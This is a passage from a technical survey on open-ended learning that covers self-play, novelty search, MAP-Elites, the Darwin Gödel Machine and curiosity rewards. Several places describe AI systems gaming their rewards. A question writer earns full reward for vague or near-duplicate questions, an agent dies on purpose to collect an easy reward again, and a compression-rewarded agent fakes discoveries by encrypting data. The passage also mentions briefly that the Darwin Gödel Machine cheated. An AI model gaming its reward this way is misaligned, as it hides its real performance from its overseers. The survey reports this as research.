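
*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a hall of fame with strategies written by a language model in Core War, a game in which programs share a memory and try to crash each other. In every round, GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified programs, and the software searched for one that did well in a battle with the champions of earlier rounds. The winner joined the list of champions, and older champions never changed.

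As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written opponents, using a single round. Together these specialists beat or tied 96% of the human-written programs, but on average each one beat or tied only 28%.

They then ran the full method from 96 starting opponents and varied how many past champions each new program faced. Over the rounds, programs beat or tied a growing share of 317 human programs that had played no part in their evolution. This happened even when each new program faced only the latest champion. To measure cycling, the researchers counted triplets in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. They found 77% fewer when programs faced up to ten past champions instead of one.

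A triplet shows that a cycle is possible, but the programs may not have gone through it. Still, fewer triplets leave fewer opportunities for cycling, and Kumar and colleagues note that the result agrees with earlier findings from AlphaStar.

There were fewer cycles, but programs from separate runs became more alike in how they performed against the human opponents, even though their code stayed just as varied. This convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. Programs also changed less from round to round, partly because each new opponent matters less as the list of opponents grows. An operator could therefore stop the cycles and still have agents that stagnate.

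### When one model writes the problems and another solves them

Language models can also train each other without playing a game. A writer produces problems, a solver attempts each one several times, and both learn from the results. The two may be separate models or one model in two roles.

The writer's reward has to favor problems of the right difficulty. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common version:

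reward = 1 − s, if 0 < s < 1

Here s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. If one attempt in eight is correct, the writer earns 0.875. The writer earns just as much for a tedious calculation that the solver keeps getting wrong as for a problem that teaches a new method. *CompassPlay* instead proposes rewarding the writer for how its problems change the solver.

The writer has more room to exploit its reward when nobody knows the right answer. A system called R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If p is the share of attempts that give this answer, the writer earns

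1 − 2|p − ½|.

R-Zero gives the question writer the maximum reward of 1 when half of the solver's answers agree. A vague question that splits the answers evenly therefore gets the full reward, and the solver then trains on an answer that may be wrong. The question writer can also fill a batch with near-copies of one successful question. R-Zero subtracts a penalty for similar questions, but it judges similarity by shared wording, so a rephrased copy may avoid the penalty.

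*Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a more reliable setup for programming problems. The writer supplies a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the true answer. A separate filter then decides whether the problem enters the training data. Running the program prevents wrong answer keys but does not show whether the problem is worth solving.

### Learnable information gain

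Systems like these often improve for a few rounds and then get worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and gave it eight attempts at each of 500 held-out mathematics problems:

| Round | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Distinct correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
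| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The researchers wanted a warning that would come before the decline. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's. The learnable information gain of round t is

C(t) = L(new round) − L(previous round),

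where L is the average negative log-probability per token under the small model. A gain near zero means that the new data is about as predictable as the old.

In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Entropy, the spread of rewards and two measures of how varied the wording was gave no clear warning. Across six existing methods, the gain fell below the alarm level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

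Wang and colleagues use the gain in two ways. Within a round, they give more weight to questions and answers that are harder to predict than the previous round's average, and none to the rest. They also stop training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. Together, the two methods averaged 53.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Stopping alone gave 52.5%, reweighting alone 51.3%, and neither 50.2%, so most of the benefit came from the stopping rule. The measurements added about 2% to the computation for a model with 8 billion parameters. Unlike the stopping rule of Yin and colleagues described earlier, theirs needs no validation tasks.

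The measure has a blind spot that matters for cycles, because it compares each round only with the one before. If the small model fits its data exactly, the gain equals

KL(new‖previous) + H(new) − H(previous),

where KL measures how far the new data's distribution is from the old one, and H is entropy. Suppose that one round is half algebra and half geometry, and the next is all algebra. Counting only the topics, KL is log 2 and entropy falls by log 2, so the gain is zero. That is a useful warning of narrowing. But if the writer then alternates between algebra and geometry, every round looks new compared with the last, and the alarm may never go off. Garbled text is also hard to predict and could raise the gain. An operator can cover the first weakness by also comparing each round with older ones.

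### Playing against saved versions

The most direct test for a cycle is to play the current agent against its own past. The operator saves a complete copy at regular intervals, including the weights, memory files, instructions and harness, since an agent can forget a strategy in any of them. These results are invented, with 200 games against each version and no draws:

| Opponent saved | Games won by the current agent |
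|---|---|
| 1 week ago | 64% |
| 1 month ago | 58% |
| 2 months ago | 38% |
| 3 months ago | 61% |

With 200 games, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 38% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Testing only against last week's version would have missed the problem. The dates should also be unevenly spaced, because monthly checks could miss a cycle of exactly one month.

A loss to an old version proves that the agent has lost an ability, but not that it is cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock plotted the results of current players against earlier opponents, and the plots showed similar irregular patchworks whether the populations cycled or changed at random. Of 22 such plots from earlier research, ten were patchworks and none showed the regular diagonal bands expected of a perfect cycle. To tell cycling from random change, the operator has to check the logs to see whether the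 same strategies return in roughly the same order.

An agent that beats every saved version of itself may have specialized in beating those versions. Opponents from a separate training run give a fairer test of general skill. If the agent wins every game even against its newest opponents, the two sides have probably disengaged, and the agent needs stronger opponents or a finer-grained score.

When one agent writes problems and another solves them, the test is slightly different. The operator can give today's solver problems from earlier months, with independently checked answers, and give today's problems to earlier solvers. If today's solver scores lower on the old problems than solvers did at the time, it has forgotten something. If an earlier solver does as well as today's solver on the new problems, the writer has probably stopped producing problems that require new skill.

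## Rewarding new behavior with novelty search and archives

An agent that trains against ever stronger opponents is still trying to improve a score, which can leave it stuck. Novelty search instead rewards behavior for differing from earlier behavior, whatever its score. It compares new behaviors with a stored set of past ones, called an archive.

### How a score can mislead

A problem is deceptive when pursuing a higher score leads away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like the wrong direction.

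Something similar happens to a two-legged robot rewarded for the distance it covers. Before it can walk, its best strategy is to fall forward as far as possible. A clumsy rhythmic leg movement could eventually become a walk, but at first it only makes the robot fall over, so selection discards it. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests might likewise keep patching a weak design because a better one would fail more tests at first.

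### The novelty search algorithm

Lehman and Stanley built novelty search on an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which tries out a population of candidates and makes randomly changed copies of the best ones. Novelty search changes only the meaning of "best":

1. Try out each candidate and describe its behavior with a few numbers, such as the position where a robot stopped.
2. Find the k most similar behaviors in the archive and the current population.
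3. Calculate the candidate's novelty, which is its average distance from those k neighbors.
4. Let the candidates with the highest novelty reproduce.
5. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.

In symbols, the novelty of candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbor.

Suppose a single number describes each behavior, the archive contains 0, 1, 2 and 10, k is 2, and, for simplicity, we ignore the current population. A candidate at 3 is 1 away from its nearest neighbor and 2 away from the next, so its novelty is 1.5. A candidate at 6 is 4 away from both 2 and 10, so its novelty is 4, and it is selected to reproduce. Once 6 is in the archive, a repeat of it scores only 2, because its nearest neighbor is now at distance 0.

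Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why an algorithm that ignores the goal might not wander forever. First, many neural networks produce the same behavior, and physics limits what a robot can do, so there are far fewer behaviors than networks. Second, NEAT, the method they use to evolve networks, starts with small networks and gradually enlarges them, so simple behaviors tend to come first. After a robot has tried the simple ways of falling over, it has to stay upright to do anything new.

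### Mazes and a walking robot

In their first experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved robots to navigate two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. For novelty search, they described each robot by its final position. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a reward for finishing near the goal, and again with random selection. They ran each version 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

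| Reward | Medium maze solved | Average trials | Hard maze solved | Average trials when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than random selection. Lehman and Stanley designed this maze to be deceptive, so the result shows how much rewarding novelty can help when the score is misleading, but not how often that happens in real tasks.

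The second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 meters on average, compared with 2.9 meters when distance was the reward. The best robot walked 13.7 meters with novelty search and 6.8 meters with the distance reward. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

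Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, because it does not reward refining a solution once it finds one. They suggest using it to find a rough solution and then improving that solution with an ordinary score.

### What the archive does against cycling

Without an archive, novelty search compares candidates only with the current population. Mouret and Clune explain in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) that the population could then move to a new area, keep no record of the old one, and later return to it as if it were new. A very small archive has the same problem. If the archive in the example above had room for only the two latest points, 10 and 6, a return to 1 would score 7, higher than any score in the example.

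In *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) observed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze. They described each behavior by 16 positions along the robot's path and tried archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 behaviors. During each run, they rescored earlier populations for novelty. The novelty of old behavior fell at first, as it should, but later rose. In one case, with the 4,000-behavior archive, it exceeded its original value. Larger archives seemed to reduce the problem but took longer to search.

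Their alternative needs no archive. It trains one network to reproduce the output of another whose random weights stay fixed, and uses the error to measure novelty. The training uses only behaviors that have already occurred, so the error is small for familiar behavior and large for new behavior. With this measure, old behavior rarely counted as novel again, and computing novelty took about a quarter as long as with the largest archive. However, each version was run only three times, and the version with the largest archive explored slightly more of the space.

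A small archive can be enough for some tasks. When Lehman and Stanley limited theirs to 250 behaviors and overwrote the oldest, novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. But unlike a long-running agent's task, the maze task ends once one robot reaches the goal, so a run can succeed even if the archive no longer contains the places other robots have been.

An archive can also help by sending a search back to areas it left too early, not only by keeping it from returning to old ones, which is the usual explanation. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) describes an experiment in which novelty search explored positions along a spiral. Novelty was measured by straight-line distance, which made the outer rings look more novel than they were. Without an archive, the search got stuck in those rings. With an unlimited archive,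 it filled them, then moved back toward the center and out again in ever smaller swings until it had covered the whole spiral. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 behaviors were too small to send the search back in this way, and single runs succeeded consistently only with more than 1,000.

The spiral is a toy problem, so these sizes don't carry over to other tasks. But it shows that returning to old behavior can be useful if the agent finds something it missed the first time. The size of the archive also determines how far back the agent can compare its behavior. If an agent stores 20 behaviors a day and keeps the latest 200, the archive covers ten days, and a behavior that comes back every three weeks will look new each time.

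### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search ignores whether a new behavior is any good. Quality-diversity methods look for many kinds of behavior and a good example of each. In one such method, MAP-Elites, the designer chooses a few features and divides their ranges into the cells of a grid. The algorithm places some random solutions in the grid and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its solution.
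2. Measure the features and the score of the copy.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score. Otherwise, discard the copy.

Suppose the solutions are programs, the features are length and memory use, and the score is the number of tests passed out of 100. The grid contains three programs:

| | Low memory use | High memory use |
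|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 75 |
| Long | Empty | 90 |

Three new programs then arrive. Each one's novelty is its distance to the nearest program in the grid, where "short" and "low" count as 0 and "long" and "high" count as 1.

| New program | Tests passed | Novelty | What MAP-Elites does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low memory use | 70 | 0 | Replaces the program that scored 60 |
| Long, high memory use | 85 | 0 | Discards it, because 90 is better |
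| Long, low memory use | 40 | 1 | Puts it in the empty cell |

Novelty search would favor the third program and score the first two equally. An algorithm that kept only the best program overall would discard all three. MAP-Elites would keep the third program because it is new and the first because it is the best of its kind.

The sum of the scores in the grid, called the QD score, rises from 225 to 275. *GAE* (2026), which describes a system for scientific discovery, notes that this sum cannot fall, since only a better solution can replace the one in a cell. This assumes that no score is negative. The QD score is therefore a poor way to detect stagnation in a live agent, because it stays the same even if the agent has stopped using most of the methods in its grid.

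Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. The grid sorted networks by connection cost and modularity. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than the alternatives and found better individual networks than an algorithm that selected only for performance. One likely reason is that the ancestors of a good network often came from different parts of the grid, so a mediocre network of one kind could lead to an excellent one of another. Mouret and Clune describe these data as preliminary, and the task was already known to be deceptive.

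A varied collection is also useful when conditions change. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes a project that used MAP-Elites to collect many walking gaits, so that a damaged robot could quickly switch to one that still worked. A long-running agent could similarly keep several methods for a task, so that it has alternatives if a website or tool changes.

Mouret and Clune say that MAP-Elites avoids cycling because it has no separate population that can drift away from its archive, and because repeating an old behavior changes nothing unless the repeat scores higher. But choosing cells at random can be slow. On the spiral, Salehi and colleagues found that a grid archive failed to cover the space in the available time because progress depended on picking one particular cell. Coverage improved greatly when they favored solutions whose copies had recently reached empty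 cells.

### The designer decides what counts as new

All of these methods depend on how the designer describes behavior. Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptions in the hard maze:

| Description of a robot's behavior | Result |
|---|---|
| Final position | Solved in 39 of 40 runs |
| 200 positions along its route | No significant loss of performance |
| Final position, on a coarse grid of 16 squares | About three times as many trials needed |
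| Distance from the goal | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

The amount of detail in a behavior description mattered less than which behaviors it treated as the same. Distance from the goal was the worst description because two robots equally far from the goal on opposite sides looked identical, even if only one had found a way through the maze.

A behavior description can also favor the goal unintentionally. In the walking experiment, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's distance from its starting point every second, and squared those distances to match the score they were comparing against. The squares of 1 and 2 meters differ by 3, while the squares of 5 and 6 meters differ by 11. Robots that walked far could therefore earn more novelty for the same difference in position. This may explain part of novelty search's advantage in that experiment, though not in the maze.

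Descriptions of programs raise the same issue. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs for ranking search results, sorts them by code length and by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Renaming every variable would make a program look new by this measure even though it did the same thing. *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026) instead sorts programs by how much information the error-correcting codes they produce carry for their size, which cosmetic edits cannot change. Similarly, if an office-work agent's behavior were described by which records or files it changed rather than by its wording, repeated behavior would be less likely to look new.

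A network can also learn the description. In the Lenia experiments described earlier, Lorantos and Spector used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each pattern into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the pattern from them. Those numbers served as the description, so nobody had to choose features by hand. But the network learns to keep whatever helps it reconstruct the pattern, which may not be what an operator cares about.

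### Trivial novelty and spaces that fill up

Novelty search works best when the world limits what an agent can do. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze so that robots could wander off into empty space. Each slightly different direction then led to a new final position, so a robot could earn novelty without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this open maze in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2 of 100. An agent that can write any text or program also has few limits on what it can do.

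One way to restrict such a search is to require each behavior to pass a minimal criterion, as in Chromaria. Another is to reward both novelty and the score. Lehman and Stanley describe a later repetition of their maze experiment in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, but rewarding both found more exact ones.

A language model can also judge whether a behavior is interestingly new. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems, OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, that aim to match human judgments of what is interesting. Such a judge could recognize that renaming variables or walking in a slightly different direction is a trivial change, which a simple distance measure cannot do. However, Epoch AI found that models can favor their own output, so a judge built on the same model as the agent might rate the agent's habitual behaviors as interesting. An operator can check for this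 by having people rate a sample of the accepted and rejected behaviors without seeing the model's verdicts.

A better judge does not help when a space has nothing interesting left in it. Stanley and colleagues write that novelty search and quality-diversity methods stop producing anything interesting within days. For example, there are only so many sensible ways to walk, and once the search has found them, it can go on finding jittery variations almost forever. They attribute this to novelty search finding new solutions to a fixed set of problems without creating new ones.

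### Archives in evolutionary coding systems

Several recent systems combine these archives with a language model that modifies programs. According to *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026), Google DeepMind's coding system AlphaEvolve and its open-source counterpart, OpenEvolve, are based on MAP-Elites. Each system builds a prompt from programs in the archive, uses a language model to write a new program, then runs it and updates the grid.

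*AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives more of the work to agents that design and run their own experiments. It divides the search into "islands", each with its own grid. An archive shared by all islands stores the code, the result and the agent's description of every submitted program, including failures. After each submission, the agent sees a summary of the best program on its island and the best one in each cell. At regular intervals, the summary also includes strong programs from the two neighboring islands.

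Keeping the failures is useful because an agent that sees only successes may repeat a bad idea. Some of the Lenia worlds plateaued when one approach spread everywhere, and the islands delay this by letting different approaches develop separately for a while. But in this design, the agent decides whether to open a program from another island and what to do with it, so an agent with a strong habit could still ignore the other approaches.

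OpenEvolve's grid can have a similarly indirect role. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) explains that OpenEvolve adds programs from the grid to the model's prompt as inspiration, without changing how it selects the program to modify. In MAP-Elites, by contrast, every new solution starts from a randomly chosen cell. A system can therefore have a grid and still mostly modify a few leading programs. An evaluation of such a system should examine which programs it builds on, as well as how many cells it has filled.

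These archives do not guarantee continued progress. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, uses both a grid and islands but includes a rule that ends the run when the search stagnates. According to *Record-Remix-Replay*, this kind of search also requires too much computation for large programs on graphics processors, where a single test can take a long time and a lot of hardware.

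### The Darwin Gödel Machine with and without its archive

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves itself by editing its own code. The software starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, it picks an agent from an archive of agents, and that agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The software then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

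The system is more likely to pick agents with higher scores or fewer offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. It doesn't measure novelty with a distance or a grid, so its results are evidence for keeping old versions and spreading effort among them, rather than for rewarding novelty directly.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, never changed. The gains came from better tools and procedures, such as replacing specific lines instead of whole files, and making several attempts and choosing the best. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and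 the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no archive and always modified its latest working version. The full system did better on both benchmarks, because without an archive, one bad change made all later improvements harder. The archive helped by keeping agents that a rule accepting only improvements would have discarded. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

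However, the setup without an archive was a weak baseline because it had to continue from a bad version even when it had produced a better one earlier. Returning to the best version so far would have avoided this, so the comparison is stronger evidence for keeping old versions than for keeping a varied collection.

The Polyglot results also show how selection can exaggerate progress. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the best agent solved 38%, but on the full benchmark it solved 30.7%. When a system picks the highest of many noisy scores, the winner has probably been lucky as well as good. MAP-Elites grids can have the same problem, because a lucky score may keep a better program out of a cell indefinitely. Retesting the leading agents on new tasks corrects for this. (It would not catch every form of cheating, and a later section describes an incident in which this system cheated.)

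A second comparison version, in which the original agent made all the changes, improved at first but soon leveled off. The full system kept finding better agents for longer, but a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. One possible limit they identify is that the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were fixed. Later systems have changed these rules. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, which could favor an agent with a mediocre score whose descendants do well.

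The benchmark was also fixed, and Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve together with the agent.

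## Rewarding curiosity and supplying new problems

Novelty search ranks many candidates after each has finished its run. A single agent that learns by reinforcement needs a signal while it is still acting, so researchers add a bonus for novelty to its reward at every step. They call this bonus intrinsic reward, because the agent's own software generates it. The total reward is

r = e + βi,

where e is the reward from the task, i is the bonus and β is a weight that the operator chooses. The bonus depends on what the learner has already seen or learned, so it shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with something.

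Suppose a familiar action earns 1 point and no longer carries a bonus. An unfamiliar action earns no points, but its nth try carries a bonus of 1/√n, multiplied by β = 2. The unfamiliar action is therefore worth 2 on the first try, 1 on the fourth and 0.2 on the hundredth. This gives the agent a reason to try it three times, and to continue after that only if it has proved useful.

### Four kinds of bonus

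| Bonus | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | i = 1/√n(s) | n(s) is how often the agent has been in state s |
| Prediction error | i = ‖predicted − actual‖ | How wrong the agent's model was about what came next |
| Random network distillation | i = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖² | How badly a trained network g imitates a fixed random network f on observation x |
| Learning progress | i = error before update − error after | How much the agent's model has just improved |

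Visit counts are simple, but they only work when states repeat. An agent that handles email almost never sees the same inbox twice, so nearly every state would look new and the bonus would not fade. Pseudo-counts address this by estimating how similar a state is to earlier ones.

The archive-free novelty measure described earlier is based on random network distillation. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Their agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a bonus for prediction error. The average human score was 4,753. The agents' behavior is still useful to study, although the scores are dated.

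The agent rewarded for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could never predict which room it would be in next. Once the distillation agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it kept jumping over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience.

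The curiosity reward and the points reward also needed different treatment when a game ended. Curiosity worked better when the agent counted discoveries in later games as part of its future reward. Counting points from later games would have encouraged a loop in which the agent collects an easy reward near the start, dies on purpose and begins again. An office agent that can open and close its own tickets could fall into a similar loop.

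### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known flaw called the noisy television problem. The agent can keep watching a screen of static indefinitely because static is impossible to predict.

A coin shows why. A predictor that gives an outcome probability p pays −log₂ p bits when that outcome occurs. Once it has learned that a coin is fair, it gives heads and tails ½ each and pays 1 bit per flip. No predictor can do better on average, however long it watches. Compare the coin with a dark room and with a lamp that switches on and off in strict alternation:

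| What the agent watches | Average cost at first | Cost after learning | Reward for prediction error | Total reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room, already familiar | 0 bits | 0 bits | None | 0 bits |
| Alternating lamp, first guess 50% on | 1 bit | 0 bits | Ends once the agent learns the pattern | 1 bit |
| Fair coin, first guess 90% heads | 1.74 bits | 1 bit | At least 1 bit per flip, forever | 0.74 bits |

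The last column adds up the reductions in cost, so it can never exceed the starting cost. The agent earns reward from the coin only briefly, while it corrects its first guess. Schmidhuber (2008) describes in *Driven by Compression Progress* how he made this change himself, rewarding his curious agents for errors in 1990 and for improvements in 1991.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. One of the two methods tested was supposed to ignore anything the agent could not affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this method fails when there is a remote control, because the agent's own action now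 causes the noise. A language-model agent can also cause noise through many of its own actions, such as calling a random-number tool or querying another model at a high temperature.

### Measuring progress without paying for noise

Learning progress solves the problem on paper, but a crude measurement can bring it back. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared bonuses in a world of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell showed a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the world each cell's picture never changed, and in the other half a new random picture appeared at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent's model predicted the fixed pictures, averaging five runs per method:

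| Bonus | Error on the fixed pictures |
|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Learning progress after one update | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

Guessing ½ for every pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned nothing useful. Random network distillation also failed when its input was the picture, because every random picture was new to it. The fixed random network removes noise from the answer the agent must predict, but not from what the agent sees.

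One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random, probably because each update trains the model on the same picture used to measure its improvement. Training on a random picture pulls the next prediction toward that picture, so the error on it falls, even though the next random picture will be just as hard to predict. Curiosity-Critic instead trains a second network to estimate the lowest error the model will ever reach in each place, and rewards the agent only for error above that estimate. Within 400 steps, the estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value.

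The experiment used only one small world without obstacles, where random movement does unusually well. The poor result for visit counts is also puzzling. The counts did not depend on the pictures, so the noise could not have attracted the agent, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* cites earlier grid experiments in which agents using counts reliably avoided noisy televisions. The cause may be the way the agent learned from a constantly shrinking bonus.

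A reward for learning progress also has to account for forgetting. If an agent's error falls from 3 to 1, rises to 3 as it forgets, and falls to 1 again, a reward that counts only improvements gives it 4 points, although it has gained only 2. Each further round of forgetting and relearning adds 2 more. In an experiment in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), the improvement-only total reached 1.42 while the learner's true change was −0.07. When the learner could train on the data used for scoring, its apparent progress was about 2.39, but it had got worse on fresh data. An operator who rewards learning progress should therefore subtract losses and score the agent on data it never trains on.

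### Returning to places the bonus has abandoned

A fading bonus can make an agent abandon a promising area too soon. Imagine a building with two unexplored wings. The agent explores the first rooms of the left wing, which uses up their bonus, and then wanders into the right wing. The deeper rooms on the left still offer a bonus, but the rooms leading to them no longer do, and by the time the agent has finished on the right, its network may have forgotten the route. *First return, then explore* (2020) calls this detachment. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes it to the combination of a distant bonus and forgetting.

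A related problem, derailment, occurs when the agent tries to go back but its own exploration takes it off course. If a route takes 100 correct actions and the agent acts at random 5% of the time, its chance of making the trip without a random action is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

*Go-Explore* (2019) deals with both problems by keeping an archive of places instead of relying on the bonus:

1. Store every interestingly different state the agent has visited, and a way to reach it.
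2. Choose a state from the archive and go back to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there and add any new states to the archive.

A later phase trains a policy to reach the good states reliably even when the environment is partly random. The archive resembles those of novelty search, but its purpose is to give the agent starting points. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of the third step, exploring after reaching a goal, by switching it on and off within one algorithm. Agents that took this step visited more varied states and performed better, on both grid mazes and simulated robots.

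For a coding agent, the archive could be a set of saved branches, each with a note on what looked promising and what remains untried. Reloading a branch takes seconds. As with APEX's milestones, an agent that sends email or places orders can return to a saved state only in a test copy of its environment.

### Should an agent get bored?

Schmidhuber's account of boredom follows from learning progress. An agent stores its history and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of it, and its reward is the number of bits it saves:

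i = C(old program, history) − C(new program, history),

where C is the length of the description in bits and both programs describe the same history. A dark room is boring because its description is already as short as it can be. Static is boring because no shorter description exists. A person choosing music, in Schmidhuber's example, avoids both the song they have just heard ten times and one so strange that it sounds arbitrary. He recommends building this drive into agents, on the assumption that understanding the past better will help with later tasks.

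Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, disputes the idea that any intelligent agent would share our boredom. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it would put much of its effort into finding better methods. As the search yielded less, it would shift to production and use its best method forever. He argues that people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, even if that desire evolved because it made us explore. They also want that novelty only at a middle level of abstraction. People shouldn't get bored with breathing or with changing their minds in response to evidence, and slightly changing the colors of a video game level doesn't make it new.

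One reply is that the paperclip machine stops exploring only because it has exhausted its options, and that any good optimizer with much left to discover would act much like a bored person. Yudkowsky can accept most of this. His machine also explores, but it uses whatever method is most efficient and stops when exploring no longer helps it make paperclips.

He raised a more damaging objection to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009. An agent rewarded for compression could build a device that encrypts a simple stream of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key. The stream looks like noise until the key is revealed. The agent can then describe the whole stream briefly, which earns it an enormous reward, and repeat the process with a new key. Rewarding learning progress does not prevent this version of the noisy television problem, because the agent would be repeating a cycle but is rewarded as if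 it were constantly making discoveries.

Learning progress can still be useful, but the objection means that somebody has to choose what the agent should make progress on. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) treats interestingness as a rule of thumb for guessing where future progress lies. It is reasonable to guide a search with such a rule, but risky to maximize it without limit.

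### When repeating the best action is right

Yudkowsky's machine is right to repeat itself under certain conditions. Suppose a known method earns 10 points per use. An untried one has a one in five chance of earning 15 per use and otherwise earns 5, and a single try reveals which. With N uses left, the two plans earn on average:

- Always repeat: 10N
- Try the new method once, then keep the better one: 0.2 × 15N + 0.8 × (5 + 10(N − 1)) = 11N − 4

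The new method is worse on average, at 7 points, but trying it raises the expected total whenever more than four uses remain. With 100 uses left, the expected gain is 96 points. The agent should keep using the method it knows if only three uses remain.

In a world that never changes, the agent eventually runs out of alternatives worth testing, and repetition is then optimal. If payoffs change from time to time, old alternatives become worth retesting after each change, and N is roughly the number of uses before the next one. Larger losses from failure make testing harder to justify. If a failed try loses 100 points instead of earning 5, the second plan earns 11N − 88, and it is worthwhile only if more than 88 uses remain.

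A perfect planner would do this calculation itself and need no curiosity bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly strengthens actions the agent has already tried, so the bonus serves as a rough substitute for the calculation. If variety is part of the job, as it is for a radio host, it belongs in the task reward, where the incentive for it will not fade.

### Environments that grow with the agent

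Reward bonuses cannot help once an agent has learned everything it can from its environment. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) therefore made the environments change too. Their agents are two-legged walkers, each paired with its own obstacle course. POET makes altered copies of existing courses and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It trains each walker on its own course and regularly tests walkers on each other's courses. If a walker does better on another walker's course, it replaces that walker there.

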